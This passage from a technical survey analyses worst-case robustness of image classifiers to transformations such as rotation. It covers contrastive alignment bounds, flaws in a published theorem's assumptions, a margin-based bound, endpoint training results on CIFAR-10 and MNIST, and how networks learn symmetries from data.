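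Concentration is in tension with the efficiency condition. Suppose two dogs share an identical crop. The crop must be equally far from both dogs, because efficiency requires it to be at least as close to each dog as to the other. When many dogs share crops, the simplest way to satisfy all these equalities is to give every dog the same embedding. A network that nearly does this can be very robust and still fail the efficiency condition for most images, for the same reason that tight clusters can score low on the nearest-neighbour test.

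Huang and colleagues tested their theory with ten pairs of augmentations on CIFAR-10. The estimated share of images outside the main part was lowest for cropping combined with colour distortion, which also gave the lowest classification error. With SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, accuracy rose from 62.7% with crops alone to 89.8% with five kinds of augmentation. These results are correlations, and the accuracies do not measure performance on the worst version of each image.

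### Average and worst-case alignment

$R_\varepsilon$ counts an image if *any* two of its versions are far apart, but contrastive training reduces $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$, the average squared distance between two random versions. Huang and colleagues assume that the embedding changes at a limited rate as the transformation's parameters change. Under this assumption, they prove that $R_\varepsilon\le\eta(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\mathcal L_{\text{align}}}$ and give a formula for $\eta(\varepsilon)$.

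The factor $\eta$ is very large. For three continuous parameters that each run from 0 to 1, a few discrete transformations such as flips, and an embedding that moves by at most 1 per unit of parameter change, the formula gives $\eta\approx122{,}000$ at a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of images exceed this tolerance would require an average squared distance below $7\times10^{-15}$. The theorem shows that perfect average alignment implies worst-case alignment, but it is not useful at the values that training reaches.

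Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, show how far apart the two can be. Their inputs have two independent coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, and the transformation multiplies $x_2$ by a random number $\theta$, also standard normal. Consider the encoder

$$e(x)=x_1+0.05\,x_2.$$

The average squared distance between two versions is 0.005. At $\theta=0$, the sign of the embedding always gives the right label. At $\theta=20$, the embedding is $x_1$ plus a second term of the same typical size, and its sign gives the wrong label 25% of the time. Reducing the coefficient below 0.05 can make the average distance arbitrarily small, but some $\theta$ will still give 25% errors.

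This example depends on transformations that practically never occur, as the chance of drawing a $\theta$ beyond ±20 is below $10^{-88}$. If the range stops at ±3, the error at either end is 4.7%. But the images that fail at +3 differ from those that fail at −3, so the worst-case error over the range is twice as high, 9.5%. Zhao and colleagues compare error rates between transformations, and that comparison would not detect this doubling.

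Their remedy is to train on the two versions of each image that are farthest apart:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}=\mathbb E_x\max_{a,a'\in\mathcal A}\|e(a(x))-e(a'(x))\|^2.$$

They prove that when this loss is small, the squared error of a fixed linear classifier changes little from one transformation to another. Their theorem makes the change proportional to $\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}$, but it should use the square root of $\mathcal L_{\text{AR}}$, because the proof bounds the change by a distance and the loss is a squared distance. A loss of 0.0001 thus allows a change proportional to 0.01.

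In practice, the program draws a few random versions of each image and uses the least similar pair. The gap to the true maximum shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/p}$, where $m$ is the number of versions and $p$ the number of parameters, so with three parameters, halving the gap takes eight times as many versions. The experiments used two to eight versions.

Even so, choosing the worst pair helped. Zhao and colleagues compared it with averaging over all pairs, using the same number of versions per image for both methods. With four versions per image, accuracy on randomly cropped CIFAR-10 images was 88.1% for the worst pair and 86.3% for the average. Ordinary SimCLR also reached 86.3%. For encoders trained on ImageNet with two versions per image, the worst pair gave higher mean accuracy than the average on nine other datasets (73.9% against 72.3%) but lower accuracy on ImageNet itself (69.7% against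 71.1%). None of these tests searched for the worst version of each test image, so the gains are in average accuracy.

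## From small embedding distances to a bound on worst-case error

If training pulls the output for each image towards the output for its worst transformed copy, fewer transformations should be able to cause a mistake. Wang and colleagues (2022) state this as a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training images,

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{clean}}+\sum_{i=1}^n\|p(x_i)-p(x_i')\|_1+\phi.$$

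Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{clean}}$ is the share of untransformed training images that the model gets wrong, $p(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities, and $x_i'$ is the version of $x_i$ on which the correct class has the lowest probability. The last term allows for the fact that the training images are only a sample. If training chooses from a finite set $\Theta$ of models, it is

$$\phi=\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Theta|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

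For a million models, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, $\phi$ is 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. For all networks with ten million 32-bit parameters, it is about 47, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Many learning bounds have the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues also allow a version of $\phi$ that measures the flexibility of the models instead of counting them.

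The middle term has more serious problems. One of the theorem's premises fails for every network with finite logits, but a similar bound holds without that premise.

### The steps of the proof

1. *From the population to the sample.* Assumption A5 lets the proof replace worst-case error on new images with worst-case error on the training images, plus $\phi$. A4 stands for whatever $\phi$ itself requires, such as independent samples.
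2. *From errors to losses.* Worst-case training error exceeds clean training error by the share of images that some transformation turns from right to wrong. The first part of A6 lets the proof replace this share with the average increase in cross-entropy loss.
3. *From losses to the distributional distance.* The second part of A6 is supposed to ensure that the loss changes no faster than the probabilities. A duality theorem then limits the increase in loss by the Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed outputs.
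4. *From the distributional to the paired distance.* The efficiency condition makes the two equal.

The proof also assumes that transformations preserve labels and do not make independent images dependent.

### The worst case in the sample and in the population

A5 is the assumption that the choice of transformations that does the most damage on the training sample also does the most damage in the population. This can fail when a network has learned every training image at every angle. Every choice of angles then gives zero training error, so none is worse than the others on the training sample, but the network may still make most of its errors on new images at 45°. Wang and colleagues admit that the assumption looks very strong, but argue that the success of adversarial training suggests it is weaker than it looks. That success shows that training on worst cases helps with new images, which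 could be true even if the worst cases differ between the training sample and the population.

The step relies on a lemma from *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018). If we move every input to its worst version for a given model, the model's ordinary error on the resulting distribution equals its worst-case error on the original one. But Tu and colleagues warn that the new distribution depends on the model, so ordinary learning theory does not apply directly. They instead bound the error over all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the original. They define this bound for additive changes drawn from the same convex set for every input, and rotations do not have this form.

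With a finite set of models, A5 is unnecessary. Whether a model fails on at least one version of an image is a yes-or-no property of the original image, as is whether it fails on the image itself. The usual argument for independent samples therefore also applies to worst-case mistakes, with the same $\phi$. For an infinite set of models, one has to measure how varied their patterns of worst-case mistakes can be, and more data may be needed. Tu and colleagues cite a case in which protection against small pixel changes multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

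### A changed prediction need not mean a large drop in probability

A6 has two parts. Whenever some transformation changes the prediction for an image, the first part requires

$$\frac{p_y(x)}{\min_{a\in\mathcal A}p_y(a(x))}\;\ge\;e\approx2.72.$$

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an upright cat a probability of 0.51 for "cat", and the same cat at 15° a probability of 0.49. The prediction changes, but the ratio of the two probabilities is only 1.04. To satisfy A6, the second probability would have to be 0.19 or lower. Even if the first probability were 1, the second would have to be 0.37 or lower. With two classes, any mistake therefore violates A6 if the correct class's lowest probability is between 0.37 and 0.5.

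In the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues checked A6 for a plain network on 50,000 samples and found that it held for just over 74% of them. This figure can only refer to the first part of A6, since the second never holds exactly. The inequality always holds when the prediction stays the same, so the failures, about a quarter of the samples, all come from changed predictions. On rotated test digits, the plain network's worst-case accuracy was about 70 percentage points below its clean accuracy. If the checked samples behaved similarly, more than a third of the changed predictions violated the assumption.

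The second part of A6 requires $p_y(a(x))\ge1$ for every training image and every transformation. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the network would have to give the correct label a probability of exactly 1, which softmax cannot do with finite logits. A network that met this condition would make no errors on the training images, and its outputs would not change under the transformations. The first two terms of the theorem would then be zero, and the theorem would not show how distances affect errors.

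Wang and colleagues need this condition because they treat the loss, $-\ln p_y$, as a function of the probability $p_y$. The slope of the loss is $-1/p_y$, which is $-1$ when $p_y = 1$ but $-100$ when $p_y = 0.01$. A drop in $p_y$ of only 0.01, from 0.02 to 0.01, raises the loss by 0.69.

Another problem is that the duality theorem compares the averages of *one* function over two clouds of points, but cross-entropy uses a different function for each label, $-\ln p_{\text{cat}}$ for cats and $-\ln p_{\text{dog}}$ for dogs. In the earlier example where cats and dogs swap embeddings, the clouds coincide although the loss rises on every image. Efficiency rules out such swaps, but comparing the loss on each image with the loss on its own copy is simpler and requires neither duality nor efficiency.

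### A sum where an average belongs

The middle term is a sum rather than an average because of the missing factor $1/n$ described in the previous section. If each of 50,000 training images moves by only 0.001, this term adds 50 to the bound on the error rate. An average would add 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

An upper bound that is too large is still valid, so the missing factor makes the theorem less informative but not false. It also hides how much a failure of A6 can matter. Suppose the correct-class probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on each of 1,000 images. Each pair of probability vectors is 0.04 apart, so the sum is 40 and the average is 0.04. Clean error is zero and worst-case error is 100%. The sum gives a true but useless bound, while the average would suggest a worst-case error of at most 4% on these images.

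Restoring the average would not have given a useful bound for the most invariant network in Wang and colleagues' 2020 check of the efficiency condition. Its distances, probably between logits, added up to 1,084 over 1,000 digits, or 1.08 per digit. Adding this average to an error rate gives a bound above 100%, although the same training method reached a worst-case accuracy of 98.8% in the main experiments.

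### Cross-entropy as a function of the logits

The steep slope disappears when one measures the movement of the logits $f(x)$ instead of the probabilities. In terms of the logits, the loss is

$$L=-f_y+\ln\sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

Its gradient is the vector of softmax probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, as *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) shows. Every entry lies between −1 and 1. A change in the logits therefore changes the loss by at most the sum of the absolute changes:

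$$|L(x',y)-L(x,y)|\;\le\;\|f(x')-f(x)\|_1.$$

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) proves this as a special case of a result that also covers other distances. For Euclidean distance, the right side has an extra factor of $\sqrt2$.

So the second part of A6 is unnecessary for logits. The first part is still necessary if one starts from the clean error *rate*, but not if one starts from the clean *loss*. As noted earlier, every wrong answer has a loss of at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. If $S(x)$ is the largest logit shift that any transformation causes,

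$$S(x)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\|f(a(x))-f(x)\|_1,$$

then worst-case error is at most the average clean loss plus the average of $S$, divided by 0.69. With an average loss of 0.10 and an average largest shift of 0.05, this gives 22%. The bound is valid but crude, because a few images with a very high loss can dominate the average.

### A bound based on the margin

Comparing the shift with the margin avoids this problem. The following bound is this text's own derivation from standard facts about margins.

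Suppose an image's correct logit is 5 and the next highest is 2, so the margin $m(x)$ is 3. To change the answer, a transformation can lower the 5 by 3, raise the 2 by 3, or do half of each. In every case the logits move by at least 3 in total. In general, for any wrong class $k$ and any changes $\Delta$ to the logits,

$$(f_y+\Delta_y)-(f_k+\Delta_k)\;\ge\;m(x)-|\Delta_y|-|\Delta_k|\;\ge\;m(x)-\|\Delta\|_1.$$

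If the logits move by less than the margin, the answer stays correct. If we count ties as errors, an image can contribute to worst-case error only if $m(x)\le S(x)$.

Now choose any threshold $\gamma>0$. An image with $m(x)\le S(x)$ either has a margin of at most $\gamma$ or has a largest shift above $\gamma$. By Markov's inequality, the share of images with a shift above $\gamma$ is at most the average shift divided by $\gamma$. Therefore

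$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\Pr\big[m(x)\le\gamma\big]+\frac{\mathbb E[S(x)]}{\gamma}.$$

All three quantities refer to the same population of images. The bound compares each image only with its own copies, so it does not need the efficiency condition, A5 or A6. It does require that the transformations preserve the correct label. Rescaling all the logits does not change the best value of the bound.

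For an invented example, take a model with a clean error of 6% and an average largest shift of 0.08.

| $\gamma$ | Images with a margin up to $\gamma$ | Average shift divided by $\gamma$ | Bound on worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | 15% | 2% | 17% |

The best of these three thresholds guarantees a worst-case error of at most 14%. With a higher threshold, fewer shifts count as large, but more images count as too close to the decision boundary.

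The same derivation works for softmax probabilities if the margin is the difference between probabilities. For the 50,000 images that move by 0.001 each, and a threshold of 0.1, the shift term is 1%, whereas the original theorem adds 50. The bound also includes the share of images on which the correct class leads by at most 0.1.

Margin conditions like this are well known for changes to the input. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses one for Euclidean distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for networks whose logits change at most $L$ times as fast as the input. When changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values, the prediction stays the same as long as the input moves by less than the margin divided by $L$. For Euclidean distance, the limit is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$. The margin in that paper is the highest logit's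 lead over the next highest, whether or not the predicted class is correct, so the condition guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. If the margin is instead defined by the correct label, the first term of the bound includes images that the model already misclassifies.

### Squared distances

Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests penalizing absolute differences between probabilities, but they recommend penalizing squared Euclidean distances between logits because these are easier to train with. In their 2020 experiments, which compared each image with a copy at one extreme of the range, neither penalty was consistently better. On rotated images, the squared penalty had the higher worst-case accuracy, 95.3% against 94.2% on MNIST and 51.7% against 47.8% on CIFAR-10. Under contrast changes, the absolute penalty had the higher worst-case accuracy, by 0.2 to 0.3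 points on both datasets.

The margin argument supports the squared penalty directly. If $S_2(x)$ is the largest Euclidean shift of the logits, an image can fail only if $m(x)\le\sqrt2\,S_2(x)$, and applying Markov's inequality to the square gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\Pr\big[m(x)\le\gamma\big]+\frac{2\,\mathbb E[S_2(x)^2]}{\gamma^2}.$$

If the average squared shift in the example is 0.01, a threshold of 1 gives a bound of 8% + 2% = 10%. However, a penalty can reduce the shift by shrinking all the logits, which also shrinks the margins, so a lower penalty does not by itself guarantee a tighter bound.

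Wang and colleagues' strongest method penalises the shift to the copy with the highest loss, which may not be the copy with the largest shift. With three or more classes, the model may classify the highest-loss copy correctly and still misclassify another. For example, a copy with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.45 for another class is misclassified, while a copy with 0.36 for the correct class and 0.34 and 0.30 for the others is classified correctly despite its higher loss.

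### How tight the bound is

The four small classifiers from the earlier table show where the bound is informative. Each classifier's embedding is a single number $z$, which we can write as two logits, $z/2$ for "cat" and $-z/2$ for "dog".

- The model that always answers "cat" never moves, and half of its margins are negative. The bound is 50%, which is exactly its worst-case error.
- The model with wide class regions has margins of 1 and shifts of 8. The bound exceeds 100%, although the model makes no mistakes.
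- The model close to the boundary has margins of 0.01 and shifts of 0.02. The bound again exceeds 100%, and this time every image does fail.

The wide regions show how loose the bound can be when it uses only the size of a shift. Those embeddings move away from the boundary, but the bound is calculated as if every shift went straight towards it.

Zhang and colleagues had already proved a bound of a similar shape for two classes and small pixel changes. A single score $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. One term of their bound depends on the clean loss, and the other is

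$$\mathbb E\max_{x'}\,\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big),$$

where $x'$ runs over all permitted versions of $x$, $\lambda$ is a positive constant, and $\varphi$ is a loss that is at least 1 when the two scores have opposite signs. With $\varphi(u)=e^{-u}$ and $\lambda=1$, an image whose score falls from 2 to 1.5 contributes 0.05, and one whose score falls from 2 to −0.5 contributes 2.7. This accounts for direction, because a score that moves away from zero contributes less. Zhang and colleagues prove the bound for any data distribution, and show that no better bound of this kind holds in general. Like the margin bound, it pairs each image with its own versions and takes the maximum over *all* of them.

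### Why the largest shift has to be known

The fourth small classifier fails only at the middle angle. Comparing only 0° and 30° would give a shift of zero, and the bound would then imply that the classifier makes no errors.

Random sampling has the same weakness. Suppose every image has a margin of 4, and its logits move by 5 in a band that covers 1% of the range and by 0.05 everywhere else. For 9.6% of the images, at least one of ten random draws lands in the band, so the average of the largest shifts found is 0.52. With a threshold just below 4, the bound appears to be 13%. The true average of the largest shift is 5, and the worst-case error can be 100%. Huang and colleagues note that standard concentration inequalities cannot simply close such a gap between the average and the largest distance.

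If one can test every transformation in a finite set, one can count the mistakes on labelled images directly and doesn't need the bound to measure worst-case error. The bound is more useful when an upper limit on the shift comes from another source, such as the design of the network. Like the bound from Uesato and colleagues, it can also use unlabelled images, but here they can help estimate only the shift, not the margins.

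If each test image has an upper limit on its shift, no threshold is needed, and we can compute the fraction of images whose limit is at least as large as their margin. For a model fixed before anyone looked at the test images, the worst-case error in the population is, with confidence $1-\delta$, at most this fraction plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of test images. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the network's number of parameters.

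### Turning samples into an upper limit

Samples can give an upper limit if one knows how fast the shift can change with the angle. Suppose the logits of an image move by 0.3 at 10° and by 0.5 at 12°, and the shift cannot change by more than 0.2 per degree. Between these angles, it is at most

$$\frac{0.3+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.2\times2}{2}=0.6.$$

If the margin is above 0.6, no angle between 10° and 12° can cause a mistake. Otherwise, one tests 11° and repeats the calculation on each half. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search, splitting an interval only while the upper bound on the values within it is well above the highest value found so far. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) applies a related search to the loss itself. Whenever that search stops, it can give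 lower and upper estimates of the worst-case loss.

The maximum rate is the difficult part, as in the covering argument. It is at most the product of how fast the image changes with the angle and how fast the logits change with the image. The first rate follows from geometry and how the program interpolates between pixels. Batten, Zheng and colleagues use this for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). They sample each pixel's value over the range, fit linear upper and lower limits, and then move these limits outwards until they provably hold between the samples too. A separate program, called a verifier, then checks whether any image within the limits could change the network's answer. Durand and colleagues extend the method to camera movements around flat objects such as traffic signs.

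The second rate is how quickly the network's logits change as the image changes. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs, so the logits cannot change by more than the image does. Even then, guaranteeing that the prediction stays the same requires a margin larger than the change in the image, which can be large because a rotation of a few degrees can change many pixels at once.

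## Gaps in coverage: training on the ends of a range or on some classes only

The bounds in the previous section depend on the largest shift in the range, and finding that shift takes many tests or a known rate of change. Wang and colleagues instead compare the model's outputs only at the two ends of the range, such as 0° and 60° for a model that should withstand rotations between those angles. This is enough if the outputs at the two ends differ at least as much as the outputs at any other two points in the range. They call this assumption "vertices", but *endpoint condition* is a plainer name.

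Let $Q_a$ again be the cloud of a model's outputs after transformation $a$, and let $a^-$ and $a^+$ be the chosen extremes. The condition is

$$W_1(Q_{a^-},Q_{a^+})=\sup_{a_1,a_2\in\mathcal A}W_1(Q_{a_1},Q_{a_2}).$$

In a finite set of transformations, some pair is always the farthest apart. The assumption is that the developer has picked this pair in advance, from intuition or knowledge of the subject. The choice looks obvious for rotations alone, but a range that combines a rotation with two shifts has eight corners, and it is much less clear which two to pick.

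### The lemma and its proof

Under the endpoint condition and the assumptions of their main theorem, Wang and colleagues state (as Lemma 5.2) that

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{a^-}+\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{a^+}\big)+\sum_i\|p(a^-(x_i))-p(a^+(x_i))\|_1+\phi,$$

where the first term is the average of the training errors at the two ends. The lemma shares the theorem's faults, including a premise that no network with finite logits satisfies. But it no longer requires a search for each image's worst rotation, which makes it attractive for training.

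The proof starts from an intermediate result of the theorem, which is that worst-case training error is at most clean training error plus the distributional distance between the outputs for the originals and those for their worst copies. The endpoint condition is supposed to limit this distance by the distance between the outputs at the two ends, and the efficiency condition turns that into a paired distance. Wang and colleagues also assume that some transformation has an error exactly halfway between the errors at the two ends, but this is unnecessary because one can run the same argument from each end and average the two bounds.

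Using the endpoint condition is a more serious problem. The condition compares clouds in which every image has the *same* rotation, but the worst rotation may differ from image to image. Suppose there are ten cats whose embeddings are far apart, and ten angles between 0° and 60°. The coordinate that decides the class is 3 for every cat at 0° and 1 for every cat at 60°. At the angles in between it is 3, except that each cat drops to −1 at a different angle. The clouds for 0° and 60° are 2 apart, and no other pair of angles gives a larger distance, so the condition holds. But when each cat is at its own worst angle, every embedding is 4 away from its position at 0°. The network classifies all ten cats correctly at 0° and 60°, but its worst-case error is 100% because it misclassifies each cat at one angle in between.

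This gap would close if, for each image, no rotation moved the logits farther from their values at 0° than the 60° rotation does. Comparing the logits at 0° and 60° would then give the largest shift $S(x)$, and the margin bound would apply. This condition holds, for example, if each logit only rises or only falls as the angle grows.

### The middle need not follow the ends

Suppose that a network's embedding of every cat rises steadily with the angle $\theta$, so that $e(\theta)=\theta/60^\circ$. The ends are 1 apart and no two angles are farther apart, so the endpoint condition holds. Now a developer adds an alignment penalty on the distance between the ends, and training reduces it to zero. The new embedding might be 0 at every angle, but it might also be

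$$e(\theta)=\sin\!\big(\pi\theta/60^\circ\big).$$

| Angle | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After it, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After it, arc | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

The constant and the arc have the same training loss because training uses only 0° and 60°. If the network answers "cat" whenever the embedding is below 0.6, then with the arc it is wrong at every angle from about 13° to 47°.

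The condition held before the penalty but fails for the arc. As the penalty brings the ends closer together, the condition becomes harder to meet, and once the ends coincide, it holds only if the clouds at all the other angles coincide too. The training loss does not enforce this, so whether they coincide depends on how the network interpolates to the angles missing from its training data.

### Accuracy angle by angle

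In the 2020 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it at individual angles. All rotations are clockwise, so 300° is the same as 60° anticlockwise. "Five angles" means that training used whichever of 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° had the highest loss for each image. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training | 300° | 330° | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
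|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 22.0 | 38.7 | 83.6 | 69.4 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 25.8 |
| 0° and 60° | 22.3 | 43.2 | 81.2 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| 0° and 60°, with penalty | 32.0 | 54.9 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| Worst of five angles | 33.8 | 38.4 | 74.7 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| Worst of five angles, with penalty | 40.1 | 48.5 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

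Training on the two ends of the range left a dip in accuracy of about 20 points in the middle. The network interpolated to some extent. No training image had an angle of 30°, but accuracy there was 14 points higher than without augmentation, while accuracy at 15° did not improve.

The alignment penalty compares only 0° with 60°, but it helped most between them. Accuracy rose by 15 points at 30° and by less than 4 points at 0° and 60°. In this experiment, aligning the ends of the range partly carried over to the middle, but accuracy at 30° was still 14 points below that of the network trained on the worst of five angles with the same penalty.

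Each of these accuracies is for a single angle. Worst-case accuracy over the five angles cannot be higher than the lowest of them, so it was at most 59.7% for the network trained on the two ends and at most 74.6% with the penalty.

### The case for training on the ends

The shortcut worked much better on handwritten digits. In the results reported earlier, training only at 0° and 60° gave a worst-case accuracy of about 94%, or 95% with the penalty, compared with 29% without augmentation. The averages in the 2020 paper imply an accuracy of about 97% at the three middle angles, compared with 99% at the ends.

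Wang and colleagues argue that the endpoint condition only has to hold sometimes, and they count every success of training on the ends with a penalty as evidence for it. In four of six settings (texture, rotation and contrast, each on two datasets), this method had a higher worst-case accuracy than searching for the worst transformation without a penalty.

That comparison is weak evidence about the condition, because the two methods differ in the penalty as well as in the angles, and because a network can be robust even when the condition fails. When both methods used the penalty, searching was better for rotations, with a worst-case accuracy of 98.8% against 95.3% on MNIST and 64.9% against 51.7% on CIFAR-10. It would be easy to check the condition directly by computing the distances for all ten pairs of the five rotations and seeing whether the pair 0° and 60° has the largest.

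The method is attractive mainly because it takes little compute, since it needs only one extra copy per image and no search. But the CIFAR-10 results are a strong reason to include a few more angles if a developer has the compute for them.

### Beyond the range

At 300°, training on the two ends gave 22% accuracy, no better than training without augmentation. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 32%, and the search with the penalty reached 40%. At 330°, which is closer to the range, training on the two ends with the penalty did better than the search with the penalty, at 54.9% compared with 48.5%.

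The penalty can raise or lower accuracy outside the range. On rotated digits, Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over 330° and 345°. The average was 89% without searching, 60% with searching alone, and 94% with searching and the penalty. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a smaller network, adding the penalty to training on the two ends lowered the average from 51% to 44%.

Some networks extrapolate much better. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional objects from a list of points on their surface. The training data covered small rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of scale, and the test data covered larger ones outside that range. The transformers stayed largely invariant to each kind of transformation, with changes of scale the easiest and shifts the hardest. On larger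 shifts, accuracy fell almost to chance for DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately and then pools the results.

For rotations, the design of the transformer offers an explanation. Its attention layers weigh pairs of points by a score of the form

$$x_i^\top B\,x_j,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the coordinates of two points and $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which no rotation changes. A network that learns such a matrix from small rotations is therefore invariant to large ones as well, at least in its attention scores. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies per object, Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that these scores hardly changed under rotation.

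This mechanism is specific to networks that receive coordinates, because the pixels of a photograph do not have such a simple relation to the angle. Even for point clouds, transformations that change angles, such as shearing, required far more augmentation, and combinations of rotations and shifts were harder to learn than either alone. The experiments measured average accuracy and average changes in the output, so the networks could still fail on a few objects at some rotations.

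### From large classes to small ones

Coverage can also be uneven across classes. A developer can program some transformations, such as rotation, and apply them to every class. Variety in lighting, scenery or viewpoint usually has to come from the data, and a rare class may appear in only a few conditions. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that has learned to ignore such changes in common classes also ignores them in rare ones.

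They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, and gave each training image one random transformation. In separate experiments this was a rotation by any angle, a lighter background, or thicker or thinner strokes. They then removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. To measure invariance, they computed the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's probabilities for a test image and for its transformed copy,

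$$\mathbb E_{x,a}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(a(x))\big)\big],$$

separately for each class. A value of 0 means perfect invariance.

For all three transformations, the network was less invariant on images from smaller classes. Showing the rare classes more often late in training helped, but the difference remained. Repetition reuses the same few rotated images and does not add new angles.

Small classes have fewer characters as well as fewer transformations, and either could explain the result. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by giving every class five original images. Larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of their five images. The pattern was the same, so it comes mostly from the variety of transformations in each class's training images.

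This fits Jang and colleagues' earlier finding that robustness carries over to other categories only once many categories appear transformed in training. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the three largest classes contain about 84% of the images, so very few classes show the full variety of transformations.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to transfer the invariance explicitly. They trained a generative model, without class labels, to imitate the variation in the whole dataset, and used it to create new versions of images from small classes. Combined with resampling, this raised accuracy averaged over classes from 42% to 50% for backgrounds, from 39% to 49% for strokes and from 64% to 75% on a set of German traffic signs. On iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, accuracy fell from 58% to 55% in a single run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generative model was too weak to preserve the features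 that distinguish so many classes. They did not apply the method to rotation, because they knew of no model of this type that had learned to rotate images.

### When a single pose is missing

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare the problem to that of a child who can turn a toy in every direction but sees heavy furniture from only a few sides. They trained networks on MNIST digits at equally spaced rotations through the full circle, leaving out only the upright images of one class, such as the 5s, and then tested the networks on upright 5s. A network that had learned from the other nine digits that rotation does not matter should recognise them.

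With eight rotations, 45° apart, three common types of network did far worse on the missing pose than on other test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. With more rotations, accuracy on the missing pose gradually rose to a high level.

Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks. Training such a network is equivalent to *kernel regression*, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. The architecture determines this measure of similarity, called the kernel, and training does not change it.

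Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and one image from each at $N$ rotations. List the $2N$ images so that the classes alternate, and suppose that the similarity between two images depends only on how far apart they are in this circular list. If one image is missing from training, the error of the prediction for it is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

The $\lambda$ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, one for each frequency at which a pattern can repeat around the circle. $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue for the fastest pattern, which switches between + and − at every step, as the labels do. The denominator is the average of $1/\lambda$ over all frequencies. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error above 1 means the predicted class is wrong.

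An invented example with two rotations per class has four images. Each image has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the correct label of the missing image is +1.

| Similarity to the other version of the same image | Similarity to each image of the other class | Error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the original looks more like the images of the other class than like its own rotated copy, and the prediction is wrong. Making the classes less similar is just enough to correct it. Making the original and its rotated copy more similar, as happens when the rotations are closer together, improves the prediction further.

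Because the formula contains only similarities between images, training on every rotation of the other class does not give the network a rule about rotation that it could apply to the missing image. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so a network that relies on similarity needs examples at nearby angles. The dip at 30° in the CIFAR-10 table fits this account, since the nearest training angles were 30° away on either side.

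The exception is an architecture with the invariance built in. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions gives an image and its cyclically shifted copy a similarity of 1, and its error for a missing shift is zero. The same network made remarkably few errors on missing rotations, which the theory does not fully explain. Perin and Deny suspect that it picks up local details that rotated copies share.

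The theory leaves out much of what real networks do, including how their measure of similarity changes during training. Perin and Deny accept that this change might let networks learn some symmetries. Their formula predicted the errors of ordinary trained networks reasonably well, but only on MNIST. The point-cloud transformers seem to learn a rule that holds far from the training examples, though their architecture already contains the inner products that the rule requires.

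Another approach is to have the network learn the transformation itself. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) used architectures that learn from examples of transformed images an operation on the embedding that corresponds to a rotation or a shift. These networks correctly classified noisy MNIST digits with rotations and shifts outside the training distribution. Dinh and Deny regard scaling the method to more complex images as an open challenge.

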